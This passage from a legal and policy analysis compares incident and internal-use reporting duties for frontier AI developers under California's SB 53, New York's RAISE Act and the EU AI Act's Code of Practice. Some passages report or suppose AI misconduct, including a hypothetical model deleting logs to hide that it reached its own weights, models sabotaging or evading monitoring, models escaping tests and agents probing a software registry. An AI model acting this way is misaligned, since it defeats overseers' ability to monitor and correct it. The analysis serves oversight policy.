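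Anthropic's reports include some unflattering information. Its report on Mythos Preview disclosed that the company had accidentally trained the model in a way that may have made its written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behavior. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic was uncertain how much this had affected the final model. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic also disclosed that it had tested the model for dangerous behavior for 24 hours before using it widely inside the company, and that employees reported being four times as productive with it on average. These disclosures show that a company can publish useful information about a powerful internal model without revealing how to defeat its safeguards. But they are voluntary, so a company can stop making them or leave out its worst findings.

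Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish redacted versions of the reports they already send to regulators, which would add little cost. They would prioritize four subjects: which worrying behaviors the company monitors and how it plans to respond, how the abilities of its internal and public models differ, what safeguards it uses, and what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. Officials could take a low share as a warning that a faulty or deceptive model had more opportunity to corrupt its successors.

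Delaney and colleagues propose a fuller report, built around an argument that the developer's internal use of its models is acceptably safe. The developer would examine whether its models and its employees have the means to cause serious harm, a motive to do so, and an opportunity to do so undetected. It would also have to present the strongest objections to its own conclusions. If a new model or an unexpected incident undermined the argument, the developer would send a revised report within 14 days, with quarterly reports as a backstop. Delaney and colleagues would keep the section on insider threats in a confidential annex, because a disloyal employee could use it to evade the company's defenses. They consider the material on the models' own behavior more suitable for a public summary.

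### The incentive to assess less

Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty can discourage companies from looking for problems. If a company must report only when it has assessed a risk, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company gains by skipping the assessment or doing it less rigorously. Read literally, SB 53's clause on summaries has both weaknesses.

Suppose two developers use equally dangerous models. One spends two months testing whether its model would sabotage the company's monitoring, and finds that it sometimes does. The other runs a few quick tests and finds nothing. The first developer has to report the sabotage to Cal OES, while the second can honestly send a reassuring summary.

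The duty to follow a published framework offers some protection. A developer that wanted to stop making assessments would have to change its framework and publicly justify the change, so outsiders would probably notice. But if the framework was vague enough, the developer could make its tests shorter or easier without outsiders being able to see it. Weak assessments are therefore more likely than no assessments.

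Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead in their reports, because their published frameworks create a written record that regulators can use against them if their claims prove wrong. They also argue that finding problems early is in a company's own interest. Both points have some force, but a written record deters a company only if somebody can later discover the truth. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check its models, and SB 53 does not require such a check. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made a similar criticism of the whole act in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that "mere transparency is insufficient".

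Confidentiality may weaken companies' incentive to avoid finding problems. Charnock and colleagues cite a concern that pressure to publish could make companies less willing to examine their own practices closely. Under SB 53, an alarming result goes to a few officials rather than to customers, investors and competitors. This is probably the best defense of the September 2025 amendment, although a company might still fear that its summary would prompt an investigation.

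Arnold and Llerena propose solving the problem with minimum requirements, so that a company could not avoid finding problems by testing less. They would also allow companies to combine and anonymize some reports, to avoid punishing those that uncover problems. The California Legislature could set a minimum requirement by mandating an assessment whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable model internally, as Delaney and colleagues recommend.

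It would also have to decide what the assessments should cover. Ziosi and colleagues warn in the Carnegie study that California will need to respond if AI fully automates AI research, which could cause extremely rapid progress. SB 53's summaries cover only catastrophic risk, and a model that does most of a company's research does not necessarily pose such a risk under the act's definition. A developer could therefore have its models do most of its research without reporting this in its summary.

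## New York: reports to an office in the Department of Financial Services

Most of New York's law will be familiar to a developer that already reports to California. The reporting form must cover the same four facts about an incident, and, as in California, large developers must summarize their assessments of risks from internal use. But New York's office has wider powers than Cal OES. It receives incident reports sooner, may share more of what it receives, and can write its own rules.

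### The act that New York replaced

Governor Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it, according to Davis Polk. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Legislators introduced the replacement, S. 8828, in January 2026.

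The December act would have let officials see more. Its text appears in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws. Large developers would have had to publish a "safety and security protocol", similar to today's frontier AI framework, with trade secrets redacted if they chose. The attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services could have asked for a fuller version, redacted only where federal law required it. Developers would also have had to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

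The replacement dropped both requirements. The attorney general can now read the redacted framework that a company publishes on its website, but the act gives her no right to the full text.

The December act also covered more incidents. Developers would have had to report stolen model weights, a critical failure of their controls, or a model acting on its own without a user's request, even if nobody had been hurt, provided the event was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm" (at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). The act did not specifically exempt these reports from the Freedom of Information Law either, so officials would have had to rely on that law's general exceptions to keep the reports secret.

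The replacement requires more than the December act in one respect, because it calls for regular summaries of risks from internal use. The December act did count a company's own use of a model as deployment, so the company needed a protocol before its staff used the model.

### The 72-hour deadline

Section 1422 of the General Business Law, published online as the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of either determining that one has occurred or learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

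The reasonable-belief test makes it harder for a company to gain time by delaying a formal decision. If the facts it already had would have convinced a reasonable observer, the company could miss the deadline while its lawyers were still debating the definition. The section does not specify which of the two starting points prevails. A company might argue that it can wait for its own determination, but the reasonable-belief test would then have almost no effect, so a court would probably apply whichever starting point came first.

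Hochul's signing memo, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), mentioned only the determination. The December act already contained the reasonable-belief test, and the legislature kept it.

A hypothetical case shows how far apart the two states' deadlines can be. On Monday 3 May 2027, an engineer at a large frontier developer notices gaps in the activity logs of a coding model that employees use internally. At noon on 4 May, her team confirms that the model deleted the log entries to hide that it had given itself access to the servers holding its own weights. The company's incident committee investigates and, at noon on 18 May, decides that this was a critical safety incident.

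| What starts the clock | New York deadline | California deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The team confirms the deception (4 May) | Noon on 7 May | 19 May |
| The committee makes its decision (18 May) | Noon on 21 May | 2 June |

In New York, the company should probably report by 7 May. It could argue that on 4 May it did not yet know whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the definition also requires. If the state agreed, the deadline would be later, but no later than 21 May. In California, the 15 days run from discovery, which SB 53 does not define, so the company might wait until 2 June, 26 days after the earlier New York deadline. The gaps in the logs on 3 May probably do not start either reporting period, because an ordinary software fault could explain them.

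New York also copied California's 24-hour duty to warn a suitable authority of imminent danger. In both states, it is unclear whether the warning replaces the ordinary report.

A company that operates in both states will probably write one report and send it to both offices by the New York deadline, but a report written within three days may contain little more than the bare facts. As in California, developers may amend their reports but don't have to. The Department of Financial Services has experience with short early notices, since its cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers also set a 72-hour deadline.

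In her memo, Hochul also promised a provision that would let a developer describe the limits of what it knew about an incident when an unaffiliated company had modified its model. S. 8828 contains no such provision, but nothing in it stops a developer from explaining those limits in its report.

### Summaries of internal use

Every three months, large frontier developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A developer can use another reasonable schedule if it requests one and the office agrees. In California, the developer only has to tell Cal OES which schedule it has chosen.

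Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that large developers consider negotiating for less frequent summaries. The office has some leverage in these negotiations because a company must report quarterly unless the two sides agree on another schedule. For example, the office could agree to two summaries a year if the company also promised one whenever its staff started using a much more capable model.

The section does not set a date for the first summary. Three months after the law takes effect would be 1 April 2027.

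New York kept California's phrase "any assessment", so a developer that has assessed nothing may have nothing to send, as in California. There is another gap because the act covers only models with some connection to New York. A model sold throughout the United States would clearly qualify, but a company could train a model in Texas, let only its San Francisco staff use it, and owe New York no summary until it released the model. If engineers in a New York office also used it, the company would struggle to argue that the model was not operating in the state.

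### Passing reports to other governments

New York's office may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities". SB 53's sharing clause does not mention the summaries, so it is unclear whether Cal OES can forward them. If a summary described a model that could help design a pathogen, New York's office could send it to a federal health or security agency before anyone was hurt.

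New York can also share reports with a wider range of recipients than California can. California lists its own Legislature, Governor and state agencies, and the federal government. New York's phrase "other governmental entities" would naturally include other states and cities, and perhaps foreign regulators. In the invented case, New York could forward the report to Cal OES on 7 May, weeks before the company might consider itself obliged to tell California. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

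The section lists factors for the office to weigh, including the severity of the incident, any continuing risk and the need to coordinate with others. The office must consider sending reports and summaries to the attorney general, who enforces most of the act, but need not send them. It "may consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security, whereas California's officials must "strongly consider" them. A developer would therefore have weaker grounds in New York to complain that officials had shared its report too readily.

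The clause does not authorize the office to send reports to private companies. If an incident report showed that a model had found a weakness in a hospital's software, the office could send the report to a public health agency but not to the software's maker. The office could perhaps warn the maker without sharing the report, as Cal OES probably could.

### The faulty records exemption

New York's exemption for internal-use summaries wrongly cites section 1421 instead of section 1422. The same citation appears in both the New York State Senate text of S. 8828 and the codified section, which the Senate's website last revised on 3 April 2026, so it is not a copying error in one version of the law.

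The exemption might still apply, because it covers a report of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use "pursuant to" section 1421, and "pursuant to" could describe the assessments rather than the report. Section 1421 requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it assesses those risks. If a company assesses a model as its framework prescribes and then summarizes the result for the office, the summary is arguably a report of assessments under section 1421. But this reading would not protect a summary of an assessment made outside the framework, perhaps in response to an unexpected problem.

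The sharing clause may have a similar flaw. It lets the office transmit "reports" or "summaries", but exempts only "any report" that it transmits. A requester could argue that a summary was never exempt, or that it stops being exempt once another New York agency holds a copy. The drafters probably did not intend this distinction, because elsewhere in the section they use "reports related to internal use" in a way that seems to include the summaries. New York's exemption also cannot protect a copy that the office sends to the federal government or another state, where other records laws apply.

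The mistake probably affects how the office would have to defend a refusal more than what the public would eventually see. The office can refuse to release an incident report by citing the exemption. If a court ruled that the exemption did not cover a summary, the office would have to rely on its duty to restrict access and on the records law's general exceptions. It might then have to justify withholding particular passages and release the rest.

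The office cannot correct the citation by regulation, because only a statute can create this kind of exemption. The legislature could correct it by changing one section number, ideally before the first summaries arrive in 2027.

### The annual report

New York's first annual report is due on 1 January 2028, a year after California's. Both states require anonymized and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents that officials have reviewed, but the New York report must also include:

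- any information that the office "deems relevant to frontier model safety";
- any changes to the act that the office recommends;
- any other developments relevant to the act's purposes.

The office could therefore write about near misses that fall outside the definition of a critical safety incident, or about research by outside groups. It could also describe patterns in the internal-use summaries, such as a rise in the number of companies whose models had evaded monitoring. California's statute calls only for information about incidents, so Cal OES would have to go beyond it to discuss these topics.

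The anonymity requirement applies only to information about incidents, so the office could name companies elsewhere in the report, for instance when comparing their published frameworks. It would need more care with the summaries, which it must take reasonable precautions to protect. Like Cal OES, it must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.

The report goes to nine people: the governor, the leaders of the majority and the minority in each house of the legislature, and the chairs and ranking members of the Senate's internet and technology committee and the Assembly's science and technology committee. The act does not require the office to publish the report, whereas California's agencies must post theirs. But the exemption from the Freedom of Information Law does not cover the report, so a journalist could request a copy if the office did not release one.

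### What the office can require by rule

New York's office may adopt whatever regulations it needs to implement the act, whereas Cal OES has almost no power to make rules under SB 53. The New York office could clarify some of what both legislatures left vague by defining a reasonable belief, publishing a required format for the summaries, or specifying what counts as internal use.

Section 1429 also lets the office "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. Examples in the section include information after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and copies of companies' frontier AI frameworks.

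Requiring companies to provide information after an incident would address a weakness in the 72-hour report. In the invented case, the office could require the company to explain a month later how the model gained access to the servers and what engineers had changed since. The statute itself does not require this follow-up.

A rule on frameworks might also give officials back some of the access to fuller versions that the legislature removed from the December act. Developers may currently redact the documents they publish, but the office could argue that a copy sent directly to regulators is not published and must therefore be complete. Developers would probably object that the legislature removed this access deliberately. They would also worry about secrecy, because the records exemption does not mention frameworks. If someone requested a copy, the office would have to rely on the general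 protection for trade secrets.

It is harder to say whether the office could require reports of near misses, such as a theft of model weights that has not injured anybody. Requiring "additional reporting" about such a theft would fit the wording of section 1429. But the legislature chose to define critical safety incidents narrowly, and a company could argue that a regulator may not undo that choice. Opponents could also argue that the phrase "may consider" allows the office to consider a requirement but not to impose one. The section's first sentence does authorize rules, but only to implement the act.

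The power to add requirements concerns information, so it probably does not extend to technical safeguards. Hochul said in September 2026 that the state could investigate an AI "kill switch", but New York would probably need new legislation to make one compulsory.

### Registration and fees

Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. Section 1428, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), requires the statement to give the company's names, main address and New York offices. The statement must also name three people whom officials can contact with questions.

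A privately held developer must also list everyone who holds a stake of at least 5% or held one in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it needs to list only owners of 50% or more. The developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the model is transferred or the information changes materially. A private company that often raises money might have to renew several times within two years, as investors cross the 5% threshold.

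The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details. California has no such register, so Cal OES has to work out which companies must send it summaries. In New York, officials will be able to use the register to see whose summaries to expect, and outsiders will be able to check whether a well-known developer is missing. Frontier developers below the $500 million revenue threshold must report incidents but do not have to register, so the office may not know that one of them exists until its report arrives.

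Registered companies also pay for the office. The department divides the full cost of administering the act among large frontier developers in "pro rata" shares, but section 1428 does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, the number of models or something else. If the office cost $6 million a year and six companies split the bill equally, each would pay $1 million, a trivial sum for companies of this size. The office can therefore hire specialists without competing for general tax revenue, but it depends financially on a small group of companies that it supervises. Payment is compulsory, so a company cannot legally withhold its share in protest.

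### Staffing and readiness

Hochul proposed the office in January 2026 as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). She wanted it to be a "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance", according to JD Supra's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda*. Under her plan, it would also coordinate the state's work on social media, chatbots and pricing algorithms. If the office takes on all of this, frontier models will be only part of its job.

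The office got its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, on 21 September, little more than three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman is a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. As deputy director, he oversees the introduction of the RAISE Act. His background suits the work of setting up registration and reporting, but the office, like Cal OES, will also need technical expertise to judge incidents. It can draw on the wider department, which, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade.

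Registration opened on 10 November, and companies have until 1 January to complete it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the attorney general's office, will lead the unit, which was still hiring. Once the unit has staff, the reporting office will be able to send worrying reports or summaries to its specialists.

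Neither Spangler nor EconoTimes mentions any proposed regulations. New York agencies ordinarily must take public comments before adopting a rule, so a regulation proposed in December could hardly be final by 1 January unless the office used an emergency procedure. Developers will therefore probably have to file their first reports under the statute alone and decide for themselves when they have a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

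## European Union: what developers send to the AI Office

Like New York's law, the EU AI Act leaves many practical details open, but a voluntary Code of Practice supplies most of them. A company that signs the Code's chapter on safety and security promises to give the AI Office an unredacted report on each of its most powerful models, normally by the day of release. The report must cover test results, safeguards and plans for the next six months. Neither California nor New York requires anything as detailed. But the Commission has no duty to publish what it learns from these reports, even in aggregate.

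### What the Act itself requires

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will. A provider is a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the notification may be due before training ends. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter duties apply.

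Under Article 53, providers must keep technical documentation and hand it over if the AI Office or a national authority requests it. They do not file it on a schedule, so regulators may never receive it. The documentation covers the model's architecture, size, training data, computing power and energy use. For models with systemic risk, it also covers evaluation results and any attempts by testers to provoke dangerous behavior. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) notes an exception for free open-source models that does not cover models with systemic risk.

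Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, they must send "relevant information" about incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities "without undue delay". The article does not set a deadline in days.

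The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, appears to leave these duties unchanged. Summaries by the law firms Addleshaw Goddard (2026) and Orrick (*EU AI Act Update*, 2026) list later deadlines for high-risk AI systems and new bans among the main changes. Neither mentions new filings about general-purpose models or a new duty for the Commission to publish what it receives.

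One amendment widens the AI Office's role by giving it sole responsibility for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own model, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The office therefore supervises both OpenAI's models and ChatGPT, which runs on them.

### Who has signed the Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the Code, and the European Commission and member states' representatives endorsed it in 2025. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Many of the other signatories are small companies that probably have no model with systemic risk, so that chapter's reporting duties may never apply to them.

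Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign the code. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories.

Companies that have not signed the Code must still comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they have to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how those measures satisfy the law. They could, for example, compare their measures with the Code's and explain the differences. The Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

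The FAQ sets no date for these explanations, so Meta could argue that it may explain its measures after it releases a model, although a signatory must normally deliver its report by release. Meta must also report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code's fixed deadlines do not bind it, but the AI Office could use them as a guide to what "undue" means.

Signatories may use the Code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission concentrates on checking whether they follow it. Signing alone does not prove compliance. The Act gives a legal "presumption of conformity" only to companies that follow official European standards, although CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says signatories have it too. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

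### The safety and security framework

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each signatory with a systemic-risk model to write a framework explaining how it assesses and manages risks. The framework must define measurable levels of risk, usually based on what a model can do, and describe the safeguards each level requires. It must also explain how the signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable.

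Companies must also send forecasts, which the state laws do not require. For each risk with defined levels, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached. For instance, a company whose models can help skilled hackers might forecast when one will be able to carry out a large attack by itself. The forecast can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the company must explain its assumptions. Officials can compare forecasts from several companies and prepare before a dangerous capability appears.

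The AI Office receives the framework without redactions, which neither state's statute requires.

Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months after putting a model on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think that the framework no longer works or that they are not following it. The reassessment must record any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them. But the Code requires companies to send the AI Office only the framework and its updates, so a record of failures might stay inside the company unless officials request it.

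### What goes into a Model Report

The Model Report covers one model or several closely related ones. It must address at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behavior. The first three overlap with catastrophic risk under the state laws, which do not mention manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks their models could pose.

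The report's main contents are:

- a description of the model, how the company developed it, how people have used it and are likely to use it, and the instructions it receives before a conversation begins;
- a detailed justification for treating its risks as acceptable, and the conditions under which that justification would fail;
- all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
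- the safeguards against misuse and theft, including the limitations of the safety measures;
- available reports from outside evaluators, or the reasons for not using any;
- plans for developing the model over the next six months, and how future models may differ from it.

The samples let officials check the company's interpretation of a test. For example, a company might report that its model scored poorly on questions about making pathogens. The samples might show that the model could have answered but refused, so someone who removed its safeguards could still get the answers. Officials can ask for more samples if the first ones are unclear.

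Five samples would often miss rare behavior, however. If a model tried to deceive its testers in 1% of runs, five random runs would have only about a 5% chance of including an example. The Code partly addresses this by requiring companies to include any run that materially helps to explain a risk, but the company has to find that run and recognize its importance.

This dependence on companies worries some outside groups. In a November 2026 open letter, The Future Society and other organizations argued that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and called for the EU to build its own capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A detailed report makes verification easier because it contains specific results that others can try to reproduce.

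The report must also explain how the model changes wider AI risks. Samwald and colleagues give examples such as a much more efficient design, a new way to train across many locations, or written reasoning that humans find harder to follow. The first two could be among a company's most valuable trade secrets. They also matter to regulators because a cheaper training method might let less careful developers build equally dangerous models.

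### When the documents reach the AI Office

Suppose a signatory learns on Monday 1 February 2027 that a model it is training will be its first to pass the EU threshold. It notifies the Commission on the last permitted day and releases the model on Tuesday 1 June. Its deadlines are as follows.

| Step | Deadline | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Two weeks after learning that the model will pass the threshold | 15 February |
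| Approve the framework internally | Four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before release | 15 March |
| Give the AI Office the framework | Five business days after approval | 22 March |
| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By release | 1 June |
| Update the Model Report | At least every six months for the company's most capable released models, with exceptions | 1 December |
| Reassess the framework | Within 12 months of release | 1 June 2028 |

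The first deadline comes from the Act and the others from the Code. In this example, the AI Office receives the framework more than two months before release but may not receive the Model Report until release day. In that case, officials have no time to study the report before the public starts using the model. The Code does not require their approval for release.

The company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, which would be 22 June here, if the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. The company must first send an interim report that justifies the decision to proceed and describes any changes to the wider risks, but it can leave out the detailed test results. Officials could therefore wait three weeks after release for the evidence behind the company's argument.

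Companies also send the Model Report to the AI Office unredacted, except where national security law requires them to remove something. A US company could therefore withhold material that the US government had classified, such as details of a test involving nuclear weapons, but could not withhold a passage merely because it was commercially sensitive.

A signatory must update the report if it has reason to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. A serious incident, a near miss or a large improvement in the model's abilities could require an update. If the signatory deliberately changes the model, it must finish the update before offering the changed version to customers. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish. Once it has approved an update, it has five business days to give the AI Office access to it.

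Developers have to send the six-monthly update only for their most capable models on the market. They can also skip it if the model has not changed or if they will release a more capable one within a month. A developer that releases a stronger model every few months may therefore rarely have to send one, though it must normally submit a separate report for each new release.

### Serious incidents

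The Code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines that depend on the type of harm. The deadlines start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Initial report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying out its own weights | Within 5 days |
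| A person's death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | Within 15 days |

A company must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. But the deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the model's involvement, so a company might claim that it was not aware until it had finished investigating. That argument would probably fail, because signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose. The Code does allow later reports in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define.

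The initial report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the events that led to the harm, the model and its role, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. If the company does not yet know some of these details, it must say so in the report. California requires only four items, which do not include the model's name.

While the incident remains unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution, with an analysis of the root cause and any patterns its monitoring found. Companies must keep the underlying records for at least five years. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

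The Code appears to cover many incidents that the state laws leave out, such as a theft of model weights that injures nobody or a cyberattack that costs its victims $10 million.

But the Act's own definition of a "serious incident" does not mention cybersecurity breaches. Article 3 requires death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights duties, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail in a conflict, so a company could argue that stolen weights count only if the theft caused one of these harms. The AI Office could reply that stealing such a valuable asset is itself serious harm to property. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not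 be.

The Commission's other guidance offers little help, because its draft guidelines on incidents involving high-risk AI systems expressly leave out reports under Article 55 (European Commission, 2025). The AI Office chairs a taskforce of the Code's signatories, which would be a good place to agree on examples.

This uncertainty has affected what companies report. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach but filed no report about an incident involving RubyGems, an online registry of software, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent security researchers revealed in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May, and said the agents had looked for ways to exploit a newly found weakness. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. It also filed no report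 after its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly.

Companies do not have to file incident reports for near misses, but the AI Office may learn of them in other ways. If a near miss undermines a company's case that its model's risks are acceptable, the company must update its Model Report. Companies must also include any related pattern of near misses in final incident reports. SB 53 has no comparable requirement for most near misses. The AI Office can also receive complaints from companies that build products on a model and warnings from the Act's scientific panel.

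### How far the duties cover internal use

The Act is aimed mainly at models on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions.

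Other parts of the Act suggest the opposite. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from releasing or using it. The Act's preamble suggests that purely internal use generally does not count as putting a model on the market, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Courts can use a preamble to interpret the Act, but it does not create a duty by itself.

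The Code covers internal use more clearly, because it defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself. A company must run lighter evaluations during development, at points set out in its framework, and may continue developing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If a model unexpectedly proved able to evade monitoring, the company would have to reduce the risk before its engineers continued using it.

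The main weakness is that a company can wait until it releases a model to send the Model Report. If it used the model internally for six months first, it would have to manage the risks throughout that time but would not yet have to send the report. If it never put the model on the EU market, it would not have to send one at all. A company that kept its best model to automate its own research could therefore tell the AI Office much less about that model than about a weaker one it sold.

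Officials would still receive some indirect information about unreleased models. The framework contains forecasts of future capabilities. A Model Report on a released model must describe how more advanced models may differ and state whether the company intends to use other AI models to develop the released one further. It should also cover any version of the released model that the company uses with safeguards removed. But it need not contain full test results for an entirely new model.

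California's quarterly summaries may contain far less evidence than a Model Report, but they can reach officials months earlier.

The Code extends incident reporting to a model's entire lifecycle, including development. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act does the same. The Commission may soon have to take a position. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over models that escaped from tests, and that these could open in December 2026 or January 2027. People familiar with the matter said the incidents might count as failures of risk assessment despite the exemption for research.

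### What companies must publish

Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary of a Model Report must describe in general terms the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Signatories can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make their safeguards less effective.

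The Code does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the company presumably makes the first judgment. It might argue that the AI Office already has the full report and that telling the public would not reduce any risk. The AI Office could answer that outside researchers sometimes find mistakes that companies and officials miss, and that hospitals and software makers need warning to protect themselves. On that view, publication would be necessary for most of the strongest models.

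There is also an exception for "similarly safe or safer" models. To qualify, a new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks than a model the company already considers safe, apart from negligible differences, and must not create any materially different danger. A smaller version of an existing model might qualify. The company must justify the comparison in its Model Report, but readers outside the AI Office might see neither the report nor a summary.

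A company that also releases a frontier model in California or New York will have to publish some of this information anyway, in its transparency report. The Code's condition matters most for models whose training compute falls between the EU and state thresholds, and for risks that the state laws do not cover, such as manipulation.

The Code's public-summary measure does not cover incident reports. If a signatory's model broke into a hospital's computers, the signatory could report the attack in full to the AI Office and publish nothing about it, unless another law required publication.

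### Confidentiality and requests for documents

Article 78's confidentiality requirement protects trade secrets, source code, public security and the effectiveness of investigations. Authorities must request only the data they strictly need, secure it against cyberattacks and delete it when they no longer need it. Samwald and colleagues confirm that Article 78 covers everything signatories send under the safety and security chapter.

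The confidentiality duty in Article 78 does not prevent officials from sharing information with one another or issuing warnings. If a Model Report revealed a weakness in widely used software, the Commission should still be able to warn the software's users, although it would have to protect the developer's secrets. Arnold and Llerena point out that the article also allows confidential exchanges with countries outside the EU under suitable agreements.

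A journalist who lives in Paris could request a Model Report under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's general law on access to documents. The Commission would have 15 working days to answer, and could extend this by another 15 in exceptional cases. It would normally consult the developer first, but the developer could not veto the release. If the Commission refused, the journalist could ask it to reconsider and then go to the European Ombudsman or the EU's General Court.

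The exceptions for public security, commercial interests and investigations would probably matter most, and an overriding public interest can outweigh only the last two. If only some passages fall under an exception, the Commission must release the rest. The exceptions also apply only as long as the reasons for them last. A description of a security weakness might deserve protection until the company had fixed it, and an old model's test results might lose most of their commercial value within a few years. California's exemption has no such limits.

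The Commission may not always have to go through a document line by line. The EU's Court of Justice has allowed it to presume that releasing documents from some kinds of investigation would cause harm. In a 2014 ruling on the power company EnBW, for example, the court applied this presumption to the file of a cartel case. If the Commission formally investigated OpenAI, it would have a stronger basis for withholding incident reports in the investigation file.

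A 2020 ruling by the same court, however, favors disclosure. The court upheld a decision by the European Medicines Agency to release much of a clinical study report from the drug company PTC Therapeutics. It held that the agency did not have to presume the whole report was confidential, and that the company had not shown specifically how releasing it would cause harm. Like a clinical study report, a Model Report contains a company's evidence that its product is acceptably safe. But a Model Report may also help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard, which would strengthen the case for withholding parts of it.

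No EU court appears to have decided which approach applies to Model Reports. A request for a short section, such as the company's general explanation of why it considered a risk acceptable, would probably have a better chance than a request for the whole document. Copies of incident reports that a company sends to a national authority may fall under that country's access law, so the outcome could differ between member states.

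### What the Commission must publish

The Commission does not have to publish summaries of frameworks, Model Reports or incident reports, or aggregate findings from them, such as the number of incidents or the most common safeguard failures. California and New York require their own officials to produce annual incident reports, but neither the Act nor the Code has an equivalent requirement.

The Act does require several other publications, which are easy to confuse with a report on the filings.

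| Publication | What it must cover | What it must reveal about the filings |
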